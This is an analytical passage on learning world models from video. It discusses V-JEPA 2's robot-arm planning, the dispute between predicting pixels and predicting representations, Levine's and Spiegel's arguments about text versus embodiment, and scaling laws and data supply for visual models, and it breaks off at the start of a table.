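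These results are strong, but the choice of training data helped the model. Assran and colleagues filtered a large YouTube collection for scenes that resembled the training sets of several benchmarks, including Something-Something v2 and the cooking videos. They excluded the benchmarks' validation videos, but V-JEPA 2 had still seen an unusual amount of footage similar to what it was tested on.

Scaling up improved results modestly. Going from 2 million to 22 million training videos added 1.0 point to the average over six recognition tests. Enlarging the encoder from 300 million to one billion parameters added 1.5 points, and longer training added 0.8. Together with higher resolution and longer clips, these changes raised the average from 84.2% to 88.2%. A larger encoder helped more with predicting a cook's next action, raising the score from 32.7% to 38.0%.

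As a general system, V-JEPA 2 is closer to Image GPT than to GPT-3. Its encoder captures useful information about what happens in videos, but a user cannot retrieve it by prompting. Each recognition task needs its own network trained on top of the encoder, and answering questions in words requires connecting the encoder to a language model.

### Planning with a robot arm

With robots, V-JEPA 2 can take a picture of the desired result as its goal, which is closer to a prompt. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset of people operating a robot arm remotely. The recordings included failures and had no task labels, but they gave the gripper's position in every frame. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the frames and movements so far.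 The researchers call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

The robot chooses each movement by search:

1. The encoder computes representations of the current camera image and of the goal image.
2. The planner samples 800 candidate movements, each of at most about 13 centimetres.
3. The predictor computes the representation that should follow each movement.
4. The planner keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal and samples new ones around them. It does this for ten rounds.
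5. The robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new image and starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC, with no further training, on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, and compared it with two other systems. Octo is a robot controller that learned to imitate over a million recorded robot movements, and they tuned it on all of Droid. Cosmos is a seven-billion-parameter video generator from Nvidia, trained on 20 million hours of video. They also tuned Cosmos on Droid, and used it for planning by search, but only in the second laboratory. Each system made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory where it was tested.

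| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | not tested | 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | not tested | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
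| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

This is impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but with only ten attempts, chance could have greatly affected the results. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup (80%) than at just grasping one (65%), which is odd because the longer task includes a grasp.

The robot also had more help on the longer task, in the form of three goal images showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. A person had already broken the task into steps, so V-JEPA 2-AC only had to find the movements for each step. Planning further ahead without such images is difficult, because prediction errors build up and the number of possible movement sequences grows exponentially. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. Goal images are often inconvenient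 too, because someone who wants a kitchen tidied, for example, would rather ask in words than supply a photograph of the result.

The comparison with Cosmos shows that V-JEPA 2-AC is faster. Choosing a movement took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and four minutes with Cosmos, even though the planner evaluated only a tenth as many candidates with Cosmos, so Cosmos was about 150 times as slow per candidate. The comparison is weaker evidence about which model has learned more physics, because the search with Cosmos was much narrower and the planner measured distance to the goal in Cosmos's own latent space, which may be a poor guide to whether a gripper is nearly in the right place.

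*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026) applied the training loss to the visible blocks as well as the missing ones, and to intermediate layers of the encoder as well as the last. This was meant to make the representation encode location more precisely. Grasping with a real robot improved by 20 percentage points over V-JEPA 2-AC, but the recognition tests barely changed, with Something-Something v2 going from 77.3% to 77.7% and the cooking test from 39.7% to 40.8%. The model and its data also grew, but if the new loss accounts for the better grasping, then V-JEPA 2 had been leaving out detail that the robot needed.

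### Changing only the target

V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos differ in size, data and method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the prediction target. Studies that change the target but keep most of the system the same provide better evidence.

Tong and colleagues, who include LeCun, compared ways of encoding images for a model of text and images. Encoders that had learned to capture an image's content beat the VAEs at both answering questions and generating images. These encoders included SigLIP 2, which learned from captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained without them, so captions probably don't fully explain the advantage. Raw pixels gave worse generated images than the content encoders but came fairly close on questions. Their performance on questions counts against the strongest form of LeCun's argument, since raw pixels contain all the detail he wants to leave out. Tong and colleagues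 consider learning from raw pixels a promising direction, especially with more computation.

The gap was larger in robotics. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LDA-1B*, trained a robot controller with 1.6 billion parameters on over 30,000 hours of human and robot activity. The controller predicts the robot's next movements together with DINO representations of what the camera will see. They chose DINO because changes in lighting, texture, background and viewpoint can dominate the training of a model that predicts appearance. On 24 simulated household tasks, predicting DINO representations instead of VAE latents raised the success rate from 20.0% to 55.4% with the full model's type of network, and from 19.3% to 48.9% with a simpler type.

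However, GR00T-EI10k, a controller in the same results with no visual prediction target, scored 51.3%. The controller that predicted DINO representations scored about four points higher, and the one that predicted VAE latents scored about thirty points lower. This is good evidence that VAE latents were a bad target for this kind of controller, but much weaker evidence that predicting representations is a large benefit in itself.

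Both studies used VAE latents as a proxy for pixels. A VAE only has to reconstruct the image, so its latents favour whatever affects the image most. They are also hard to use for other tasks, because training doesn't require them to separate, for example, a cup from the table.

Pixel prediction can also be a step towards good representations. In *Rethinking JEPA*, a study from Apple, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a target encoder by predicting pixels and then froze it. They then trained a second network to predict the frozen encoder's representations. Freezing the target prevents the two networks from collapsing together. The second network did better than V-JEPA 2's encoders on a range of video tests and used computation more efficiently. It did well even when the first encoder was small and mediocre. So predicting representations may be the better final stage of training,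 even if the representations come from pixel prediction.

### The case for video generators

Supporters of video generation can fairly reply to the example of the leaves that hardly anyone predicts raw pixels any more. Most video generators work on latents, which are compressed representations that already omit much of the pixel detail.

A VAE drops detail that viewers would hardly miss, whereas a JEPA drops detail that is hard to predict. Viewers would notice if a tree's leaves were missing, so the VAE keeps them in its latent representation, and the generator has to use capacity to model how they move.

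Majumdar (2026), a robotics researcher at Princeton, found the arguments for predicting representations convincing until he worked with Google's video model Veo. In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, he reports that video models were already useful for testing robot controllers, generating training data and planning. He expects them to remain the leading world models for robotics for another two to three years.

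One of his reasons is that "predict the next frames" is a completely specified task, while "predict what is predictable" is not, as the problem of collapse shows. Progress is also easier to measure with video, because there are standard scores for clip quality, while a lower JEPA loss does not necessarily mean better performance on anything else. A vision-language model can also reject unrealistic clips from a set of generated ones, which would be harder if the predictions were lists of numbers.

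Testing a robot controller inside a model also usually requires the model to generate images, because the controller takes camera views as input. Researchers can edit the first frame, for example to add an unfamiliar object, and see how the controller responds. Majumdar's main argument, though, is that film and social media companies will pay for better video models whether or not they help robots, just as the games industry paid for the depth cameras that robots later used.

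He acknowledges that objects in the video models' output duplicate, vanish or change shape, especially after something has hidden them from view, and that robotics models struggle to produce good video for longer than 20 to 30 seconds. He thinks predicting every pixel over minutes or hours is both extremely hard and unnecessary. He would bet that in about five years JEPAs will be a critical component of robot world models, probably alongside video generators.

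Majumdar also asks whether the features that are easiest to predict are the ones a robot needs, which seems to me the hardest question for JEPAs.

A child who runs into the road is hard to predict and matters more than anything else in the scene. As one remedy, LeCun's paper suggests also training the model to predict some quantities known to matter for the task. That would help, but it requires someone to decide in advance what matters, which a general system is not supposed to need.

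### The target of prediction and the scale of prediction

The two sides largely agree on prediction at scale, and much of their dispute is about whether models should predict pixels or representations. Both train large networks to predict parts of unlabelled video from other parts, and both find that more data and larger networks help. LeCun is referring to models that generate tokens when he writes that scaling is not enough. His colleagues at Meta scaled V-JEPA 2 in much the same way as others scale video generators.

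LeCun also argues that a small child has taken in more data than a language model. His slides put the training text of a typical language model at about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, for a total of 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. But if most visual detail is not worth predicting, as LeCun maintains, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the child's waking hours, and the child is still far better at handling cups, so a lack of footage is evidently not the only problem.

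The experiments support a narrower claim about the prediction target than LeCun's. They favour representations of content over VAE latents, at least for the models tested. They do not support his advice to abandon generative models, because the models of Tong and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues are themselves generative. Both use flow matching, so they can produce several different futures, whereas V-JEPA 2 produces one. Generative models can therefore predict representations, and those that do have performed well so far.

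It is unclear how much a machine can learn by watching, whether it predicts pixels or representations. LeCun lists this as an open question, since some knowledge of causes may require acting on the world. Others doubt video because they think language models get their abilities from the human thought recorded in text, and that video contains much less of it.

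## The view that text worked because it records human thought

Sergey Levine is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) asks why models learned to reason from text and not from video, which is abundant and shows the physical world directly. He argues that a model that learns to predict text copies the results of human thinking because people write the text, while a camera records only the things people think about.

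### Copying minds instead of learning the world

Levine argues against the inference that people may learn by something like the rule used to train language models, and that a model applying this rule to video would therefore come to understand the physical world as people do. The inference is based on the rule being simple and producing systems that do many of the things a mind does. Physicists accept Hooke's law, which relates the force of a spring to how far it is stretched, for similar reasons, since it is simple and predicts well.

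The other possibility, according to Levine, is that language models got their abilities indirectly from human minds, through the text people wrote. He calls their training "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", which produces a crude copy of human cognition.

Johannes Kepler spent years on Tycho Brahe's records of the night sky before he found that planets move in ellipses. A textbook gives the result in a sentence, often with the reasoning, and a language model only has to learn to predict that text. A video model trained on footage of the night sky would have to work out the orbits from the planets' changing positions, with no hint that an orbit is a useful concept.

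If Levine is right, the success of language models shows that a model can learn concepts by predicting text written by people who already have them. It is much weaker evidence that a model can discover those concepts by predicting raw observations, as one trained only on video would have to. This would remove one of the main reasons to expect video prediction to succeed, though it wouldn't prove that it will fail.

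The copy is also incomplete. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes language as a record of a small but important part of people's models of the world, the part worth sharing. Animals have such models without language. For example, a cat can judge a jump, though nobody has written down how it does so.

### Clouds or pedestrians

Levine made a related point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. In text, unlike in raw video, people have already picked out the parts they care about. If a camera points out of a window at clouds, water, cars and people, one way to predict the scene better is to study how people behave in crowds. Another is to study the water droplets and ice in the clouds, and someone could spend decades on that without ever getting to the pedestrians.

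This sounds like LeCun's complaint about the leaves, but the remedy is different. LeCun wants a model to leave out what it can't predict. That wouldn't necessarily exclude clouds, which are partly predictable but no use to someone crossing the road. Levine would select by purpose, because a robot with a job to do has a reason to attend to some things and ignore others. He compares learning without a known purpose to watching recordings of many sports for a year and only then finding out that you will be playing tennis. You would have learned much more if you had known at the start.

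That at least partly answers Majumdar's question about whether the most predictable features are the ones a robot needs. But a general system also needs features that will matter for tasks it hasn't been given yet. Levine's solution is to train on a wide range of tasks. In the podcast episode *Sergey Levine* (2026), he told Ryan Peterman that even a warehouse robot would benefit from data on putting away cutlery, and admitted that people who build warehouse robots find this hard to accept.

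### What should happen if Levine is right

His argument implies that video prediction should teach a model what objects are present, where they are and how they move, but little abstract reasoning. It also implies that video should help most when it shows people acting with a purpose, because their movements reflect some of their thinking, so an hour of someone repairing a bicycle should help more than an hour of waves.

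The evidence available when he wrote fits the first prediction. Image GPT learned to separate kinds of objects and V-JEPA 2 learned to recognise motion, but neither showed any sign of abstract reasoning. This support is weak because other explanations fit just as well. The models may have been too small, or they may have used their capacity on textures. V-JEPA 2 could hardly have shown reasoning, since nobody can prompt it with a problem. Yang and colleagues began from the same puzzle but concluded that researchers have yet to make full use of video.

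The Veo 3 study appeared three months after Levine's essay and claimed that the model showed early forms of visual reasoning. The title of a December 2025 paper, *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, extends the claim to harder puzzles. Solving a maze might count as perception and dynamics, but Sudoku is much harder to describe that way, so reliable success at it would be evidence against Levine's first prediction.

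A defender of Levine could reply that these models had already absorbed human thought. Language models wrote Veo 3's training captions, and another rewrites its prompts. The web also has plenty of videos of people solving puzzles. This reply is plausible, but it weakens Levine's contrast between text and video. If captions and puzzle videos contain enough thought to teach reasoning, then video differs from text only in how much thought it contains, and developers could look for more videos that contain it.

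### Thought in video, and text without much thought

Video does contain a lot of thought, in speech, writing, demonstrations and edited stories. Predicting the next line on the board in a filmed mathematics lecture takes the same algebra as predicting it in a textbook. When a woman in a film hears a noise and the next shot shows the door behind her, a model needs some idea of what she is wondering about to predict that shot. Even a home video reflects someone's decisions about where to point the camera.

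Developers have often removed this material or turned it into text. Emu3's team discarded clips with a lot of visible writing, which probably included many lectures. Emu3.5's team kept the speech from its videos as transcripts, so the model may have learned to reason from the words rather than the pictures.

A better test of Levine's view would therefore compare different kinds of video. Researchers could train identical models on equal amounts of security footage, cooking demonstrations and lectures, without sound or captions, and then give them the same reasoning problems. If Levine is right, the lectures should help most and the security footage least. Comparing text with video can't show whether he is right, because the two also differ in noise, sequence length and how easy it is to ask the model a question.

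There is also text that took little reasoning to produce, such as server logs, football results and tables of temperatures. Levine's side can fairly answer that even a table of temperatures contains human concepts, because someone decided that temperature was worth measuring, and where and when to measure it. But the table doesn't contain any worked reasoning.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by researchers at MIT, is a more serious challenge to this view. The researchers think that very different models, trained on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared representation of the world. Quanta Magazine describes text and images as shadows of the same reality. If the researchers are right, a language model learns about the world through what people write, and not just about the writers.

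But Levine should also expect convergence. Human concepts fit the world reasonably well, since people need to distinguish things like cups and tables to live in it. A model that copied those concepts from text would therefore resemble a model that learned from images, even if it had learned about the world only through people. We can't tell from the resemblance alone which explanation is right.

### Robot experience first, video second

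In his 2026 interviews, Levine was more concerned with the order in which robots should learn from different kinds of data. He told Peterman that he would start with robot data and add YouTube videos afterwards, the reverse of what many people want to do. He argued that someone who watches a cook reach for the salt understands the movement because they have salted food themselves. He made the same argument to Brian Heater in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), using the example of a pilot who learns from an unrealistic flight simulator because they already know roughly how the real world works.

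He has some evidence for this. In a project he described to Peterman, models trained on more robot data had more similar representations of a person and a robot doing the same task. That supports adding video to robot experience, but it doesn't show that starting with video and adding robot experience is worse. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained in that order and learned to pick up cups.

Levine has also found a use for visual prediction as a form of reasoning. Physical Intelligence had no recordings of one of its robot arms, a UR5, folding a T-shirt. Its model first generated an image of what the arm and the shirt should look like at the next stage of the task, then worked out the movements needed to reach that stage. With this extra step, the arm could fold the shirt. Levine thinks written steps are best for decisions such as opening the drawer before putting away the cutlery, and images for spatial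 problems. This gives visual prediction a bigger role than readers of his essay might expect, although the system also depends on robot data and a language model.

Levine's robots also still learn by copying human thought from writing. He told Heater that when a robot makes a poor decision, someone can write down what it should have been thinking at that moment, and the model then trains on the correction.

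### The argument that embodiment must come first

*AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), an essay in The Gradient by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, makes a separate argument that joining text, images and actions in one model will not produce general intelligence. Spiegel thinks researchers should instead start with a system that acts in an environment, and let its ways of handling words and images develop from there.

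He first argues that a general intelligence must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and cook a meal, and that no one can fully reduce such tasks to symbols. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way.

In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a transformer on lists of legal Othello moves, then found that they could work out the board position from the network's internal activity. Many people took this as evidence that predicting sequences can give a model an understanding of the world those sequences describe. Spiegel replies that the moves in Othello determine the board completely, whereas no description in words determines the physical world. He also cites evidence that the network relied partly on rules of thumb that don't hold in every game.

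The experiment is also some evidence against Levine's view. The network learned a lot about a board it had never seen, even though the moves only had to be legal and so contained little human strategy to copy. However, Othello is a very small game without noise, and its notation had already divided it into the right units.

Spiegel goes further and doubts that language models understand what they write. People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges are. A program could instead reject it with a special grammar rule that allows apples to be in fridges but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn a huge number of such rules, and Spiegel conjectures that language models do something like this.

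Levine's interview with Patel contains a good counterexample. A language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which people use almost entirely to show how single words are pronounced, so the model has probably never seen a recipe written that way. Language models have since proved conjectures that no person had managed to prove, which is hard to explain by memorised rules about which words go together. If the rules are abstract enough to produce new mathematics, it is not clear what Spiegel thinks is missing, at least outside physical tasks.

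Spiegel also objects to how developers join modalities. They often train separate networks for images and text, then align the representations of a picture and its caption. But one picture can have many correct captions, from "a dog" to a full paragraph, and a robot can carry out one instruction with many different movements. Even in a shared space, separate decoders produce the details of each kind of output, so the model may have no consistent concept of a cup. Emu3 avoids some of this because one transformer predicts both its text and its visual codes, although it still needs a separate tokenizer for images. Spiegel suggests using one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around.

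Spiegel agrees with Levine that language models acquire concepts that people spent a very long time developing, without learning how to develop such concepts themselves. Both think a machine has to act in the world to understand it well. They disagree about how useful the acquired concepts are. Spiegel expects the multimodal approach to fail in the near term. Levine told Patel that common sense from language models was tremendously important for robots, for example in guessing what might happen to someone who walks past a slippery-floor sign. Levine thinks researchers already have most of the right pieces and need to put them together properly.

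Levine has the better evidence on this point, because robots built on language models already fold laundry and clean kitchens, though not yet reliably. The closest thing to an experiment in Spiegel's essay is his own paper, in which image-classifying agents developed abstract symbols by communicating with one another. That result is interesting, but it is far from showing that such agents could do a physical task like cooking a meal.

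### Adding vision to a language model

A middle position is that developers should add vision to a language model instead of replacing it with a video model. Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, takes this approach. Its π0 robot controller starts from Gemma, Google's publicly available language model, with a vision encoder attached. The company then adds a module that produces the robot's movements by flow matching. Levine described the combination of language model and vision encoder to Patel as a language model with a "little pseudo visual cortex grafted to it".

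The case for this follows from his essay. The language model supplies concepts and ways of reasoning that would be very hard to rediscover from video. Vision supplies what people seldom write down, such as exactly where a cup's handle is and how far the cup has tipped. Tong and colleagues also want to add vision to language, but for a different reason. They think text leaves out too much. According to The Decoder, they call text a lossy compression of reality and compare language models to Plato's prisoners, who can describe the shadows on the wall but have never seen the objects.

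A forum post with a similar title, *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave*, offers an intuition for the same view. The writer had learned the Korean alphabet but not the language, and was trying to understand a leaflet at a temple festival in Korea. Pictures would help in that situation. The comparison is limited, because language models have learned to translate Korean from text alone, which the writer could not have done from a leaflet.

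Vision lets a language model do more, but whether it also makes the model better at problems posed in words is much less certain. Patel relayed an objection from a Google DeepMind researcher, who thinks that training on images and video does little for a model's performance on text because visual input is compressed pixels, while text is already at the level of meaning. If that is the reason, a content encoder such as SigLIP 2 should help more than a VAE. Joint-training experiments can test whether visual data improves performance on text by comparing models that differ only in whether their training data included images or video.

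## How visual prediction scales, and how much video there is

To train on video at the scale of a language model, developers need to know how fast prediction error falls as the model grows and whether there is enough footage to train a large one. For text, OpenAI's *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020) reported that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation, and that some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Several groups have since fitted similar scaling laws to images and video. Those curves are also smooth, but the groups disagree about how much data a visual model needs, which affects forecasts of when developers will run short of training data.

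### How to fit a scaling law

Most fits use a formula with a floor:

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α

C is the computation used in training and C₀ is a constant. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, which is an estimate of how unpredictable the data is. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls. If α is 0.14, for example, ten times the computation removes 28% of the loss above E.

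A developer also has to divide the computation between a larger model and more data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations will train a model of 10 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or one of a billion parameters on only a billion tokens. The first model is probably too small to learn much from so much data, and the second has seen too little. The usual way to find the best size in between is the IsoFLOP method:

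1. Fix a budget and train models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows.
2. Plot their losses against the logarithm of model size. The points form a shallow valley, and the lowest point of a fitted parabola gives the best size for that budget.
3. Repeat this for several larger budgets.
4. Plot the best size against the budget on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Its slope is the exponent a in N ∝ C^a.

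Since C is proportional to N times D, the best amount of data grows as C^b, with b = 1 − a.

A method that needs less computation is to train each model once, track its loss throughout, and record which model has the lowest loss at each level of computation. Another is to fit a single formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to all the runs. At the best split between N and D, N^α is proportional to D^β, which gives a = β/(α + β). This method needs the least computation but requires the most assumptions about the shape of the curves.

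The exponents a and b describe how to divide compute between model size and training data, while the α in the first formula describes how quickly the loss falls as compute increases. A kind of data can therefore need many tokens and still have a loss that falls quickly.

### The first laws for images and video

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained GPT-style transformers at OpenAI on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. The loss followed a power law with a floor in every case. Their video experiment was tiny by present standards. It used about 700,000 clips with a total length of around 100 hours, or half a second each, at 64 by 64 pixels. A tokenizer turned each frame into 256 codes, and the models predicted 16 frames in a row. The fitted law was

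L(C) = 0.95 + (C / 0.000022)^−0.14

with the loss in nats per code and C in PF-days. One PF-day is the computation done in a day at a quadrillion operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Henighan and colleagues also found that larger image models can keep improving in useful ways even when their generative loss has almost reached its floor. After the models were fine-tuned to classify photographs, the larger ones still made fewer errors. This supports the view that one recipe works for every kind of data, because it suggests that the last small reductions in loss can reflect knowledge of what is in the picture. The classification results do not show whether those reductions also reflect better predictions of the state of a scene.

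The best model size for a given amount of computation, C, grew as roughly C^0.7 for every kind of data, with exponents of 0.71 for video and 0.73 for text. At that rate, most extra computation would go into larger models, and the data would grow slowly. However, DeepMind's 2022 study of the language model Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) attributes the earlier result for text largely to leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, when counting model size. The exponent for video is therefore doubtful too.

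Pearce and colleagues used newer methods to measure again how compute should be split between model size and data. They trained models on 8.6 years of people playing the video game Bleeding Edge, with the players' button presses recorded. The models learned to predict the codes of the next frame from earlier frames and actions. With a tokenizer that produced 256 codes per frame, the best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best amount of data as C^0.51, where C is training compute. This is close to Chinchilla's result for text. With one that produced 540 codes per frame, the exponents were 0.62 and 0.37.

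The exponents depend partly on the tokenizer, so it is misleading to speak of a single scaling law for video. Pearce and colleagues also found, in recordings of a robot arm and in text, that less compression favoured putting more of the budget into model size. For text, the model-size exponent was 0.66 when each character was a token and 0.44 with GPT-2's tokenizer, which packs several characters into most tokens.

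They also tested their law by training a model of 894 million parameters with about ten times the computation of the runs used for the fit. The best model size and amount of data agreed well with the prediction. This is good evidence that developers can use small runs to plan a moderately larger one, provided they keep the tokenizer and the type of data fixed.

### Does visual loss fall more slowly?

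Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, compared the rate of improvement with GPT-3's. They trained a family of next-token models, called Toto, on images and unlabelled video. For the scaling study they used six sizes, from 15 million to 1.9 billion parameters, and fitted

L(C) = 7.32 · C^−0.0378

The corresponding law for GPT-3 is 2.57 · C^−0.048. Ten times the computation therefore cuts Toto's loss by about 8% and GPT-3's by about 10%. This difference compounds, so halving the loss would take about 92 million times the computation for Toto, compared with 1.9 million times for GPT-3, if the curves continued that far.

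Rajasegaran and colleagues conclude that visual prediction scales, but more slowly than text, though they say the two laws are not directly comparable. One reason is that neither formula has a floor. In Henighan and colleagues' law for video, going from 1 to 10 PF-days lowers the total loss by only 5%, from 1.17 to 1.11, but lowers the part above the floor by 28%. Fitting a formula without a floor to that range would give an exponent of about 0.02 instead of 0.14. Toto's low exponent may therefore mean that much of the detail in its frames is unpredictable, rather than that the model is slow to learn the predictable part.

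These laws are for next-token prediction, while most video generators use diffusion or flow matching. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* that video diffusion models follow power laws too. Several of them worked at Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling. They fitted the laws to models of 17 to 260 million parameters, then predicted the loss of a model with 1.07 billion parameters and of one with 0.72 billion that trained on much more data. The predictions were off by 0.03% and 0.15%. These are percentages of the total loss, which includes a floor that scaling can't reduce, so the errors are larger as a share of the part it can.

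The best model size in their study grew with compute, C, as C^0.41, so data should grow as roughly C^0.59. Yin and colleagues found that this kind of result depends heavily on training settings. Video diffusion was more sensitive than language modelling to the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and to the batch size, the amount of data behind each adjustment. Two ways of estimating the model-size exponent disagreed by 0.16 when every model used the same fixed settings, but by only 0.015 when each model used its best settings. Yin and colleagues caution that their models were small and their videos low-resolution, and that larger models at higher resolution would need a new fit.

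### How fast the need for visual data grows

The studies discussed so far fitted scaling laws for visual data separately and compared them with text laws from other work, but Tong and colleagues fitted both in the same networks. They used the IsoFLOP method and measured the loss separately on held-out web text and images. For text, the best model size grew with computation C as C^0.47 and the best amount of data as C^0.53, again close to the Chinchilla result. For images, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63, so extra computation should go mainly into more data.

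The consequence is easier to see in terms of model size. If N grows as C^a and D as C^b, then D grows as N^(b/a):

- text: D ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13
- images: D ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70
- images relative to text: N^(1.70 − 1.13) = N^0.57

The visual data needed per unit of text grows as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 14 times as much visual data per unit of text as a model with 1 billion, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about 51 times as much.

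These factors describe growth, so turning them into amounts requires a starting point. A common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study is 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers have little to replace it with for video. For example, *VideoFlexTok* (2026), which introduced a new video tokenizer, assumed that the rule carries over from text and trained one model on four times as much data in case it doesn't. If a model of a billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens of each kind, the exponents imply:

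| Parameters | Text tokens | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| 100 billion | 3.6 trillion | 50 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 49 trillion | 2,500 trillion |

If the mix of text and images stays fixed as a model grows, the developer must either train it on too little visual data or waste computation on extra text. Increasing the visual share as the model grows avoids this, but at a trillion parameters about 98% of the tokens would be visual.

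Tong and colleagues propose a mixture-of-experts design to reduce the mismatch. Such a network sends each token to only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts, so it can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. When the network had 16 times as many experts as it used per token, the exponents for N and data were 0.41 and 0.59 for text and 0.36 and 0.64 for images, with N counting only active parameters. The gap between the two data exponents halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. By the same calculation as before, the relative need for visual data would grow about 5 times from 1 billion to 100 billion active parameters, and about 10 times from 1 billion to a trillion.

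The gap between how much data text and images need narrowed mainly because text came to need more, while the amount needed for images barely changed. The smaller gap makes it easier to train one network on both, but it doesn't help a developer who is short of text.

### How firm the exponents are

The factor of 51 is extrapolated from much smaller runs. The largest run by Tong and colleagues used about 10²¹ operations (12 PF-days), while GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as much in 2020. A model with a trillion parameters and 2,500 trillion visual tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations, 15 million times as much as their largest run.

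Small errors in the exponents greatly change the result of an extrapolation this long. If the exponent for visual model size were 0.40 instead of 0.37, the factor at a trillion parameters would be 13 instead of 51. Changing the tokenizer shifted Pearce and colleagues' exponent by 0.13, more than four times that difference.

The result also applies more to images than to video. Tong and colleagues included video in the training data, but they measured the visual loss on held-out still images with captions. A model that predicts a frame of video can copy much of it from the previous frame, which it can't do with a single photograph, so the exponents for video may differ.

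Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report quite different numbers in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, a July 2026 study from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They trained mixture-of-experts models on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. For text, the best model size grew as C^0.65 and the best amount of data as C^0.35, where C is training compute. For the multimodal data, the model-size exponent fell from 0.69 to 0.62 as the ratio of multimodal to text tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.3. More visual data therefore also shifted the best split towards data in this study, but only modestly, and most extra compute would still go into larger models.

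| Study | Data whose loss it measures | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | Video codes | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Pearce and colleagues | Game frames, 256 codes each | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Pearce and colleagues | Game frames, 540 codes each | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Yin and colleagues | Video latents | 0.41 | about 0.59 |
| Tong and colleagues | Still images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
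| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Still images | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues at Tencent | Images with text | 0.69 to 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.38 |

The results probably disagree partly because the models predict different things. Tong and colleagues measured how well their models generate images. The Tencent models take in images as patches, but the study describes no way for them to generate images, so their multimodal loss presumably measures how well they predict the accompanying text. Learning to interpret images may well require less data than learning to generate them.

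That can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies also disagree about text. The exponent for model size in their mixture-of-experts models is 0.65 in one study and 0.41 in the other. The Tencent study leaves embedding parameters out of its count of model size, a practice Pearce and colleagues blame for the inflated exponents of 2020. I am therefore more inclined to trust the direction of Tong and colleagues' result than the Tencent figures, especially since video diffusion also favoured data. I would not rely on the factor of 51.

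### How much video there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the supply. It compared the growth of training sets with the amount of public text written by people. According to Hwang and colleagues, the estimate for the world's video is about 1,350 trillion text-token equivalents, or about 2.6 times the indexed web. Based on the table above, that would be plenty for a model of 100 billion parameters, but only about half of what a trillion-parameter model would need.

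To make such an estimate, one multiplies the number of seconds of video by a number of tokens per second. Both are very uncertain. For the first, Rajasegaran and colleagues give a figure of 156 million hours for YouTube, with no better source than "the web". For the second, the tokenizers and frame rates in published models offer a wide choice. *Emu3* used 24,576 tokens per second of video. *Semantic Delta Tokens for Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses 480 for a five-second clip, because its tokens record mainly how the scene changes and a diffusion model fills in the appearance. Applied to the same 156 million hours, these rates give:

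| Encoding | Tokens per second | Trillions of tokens on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
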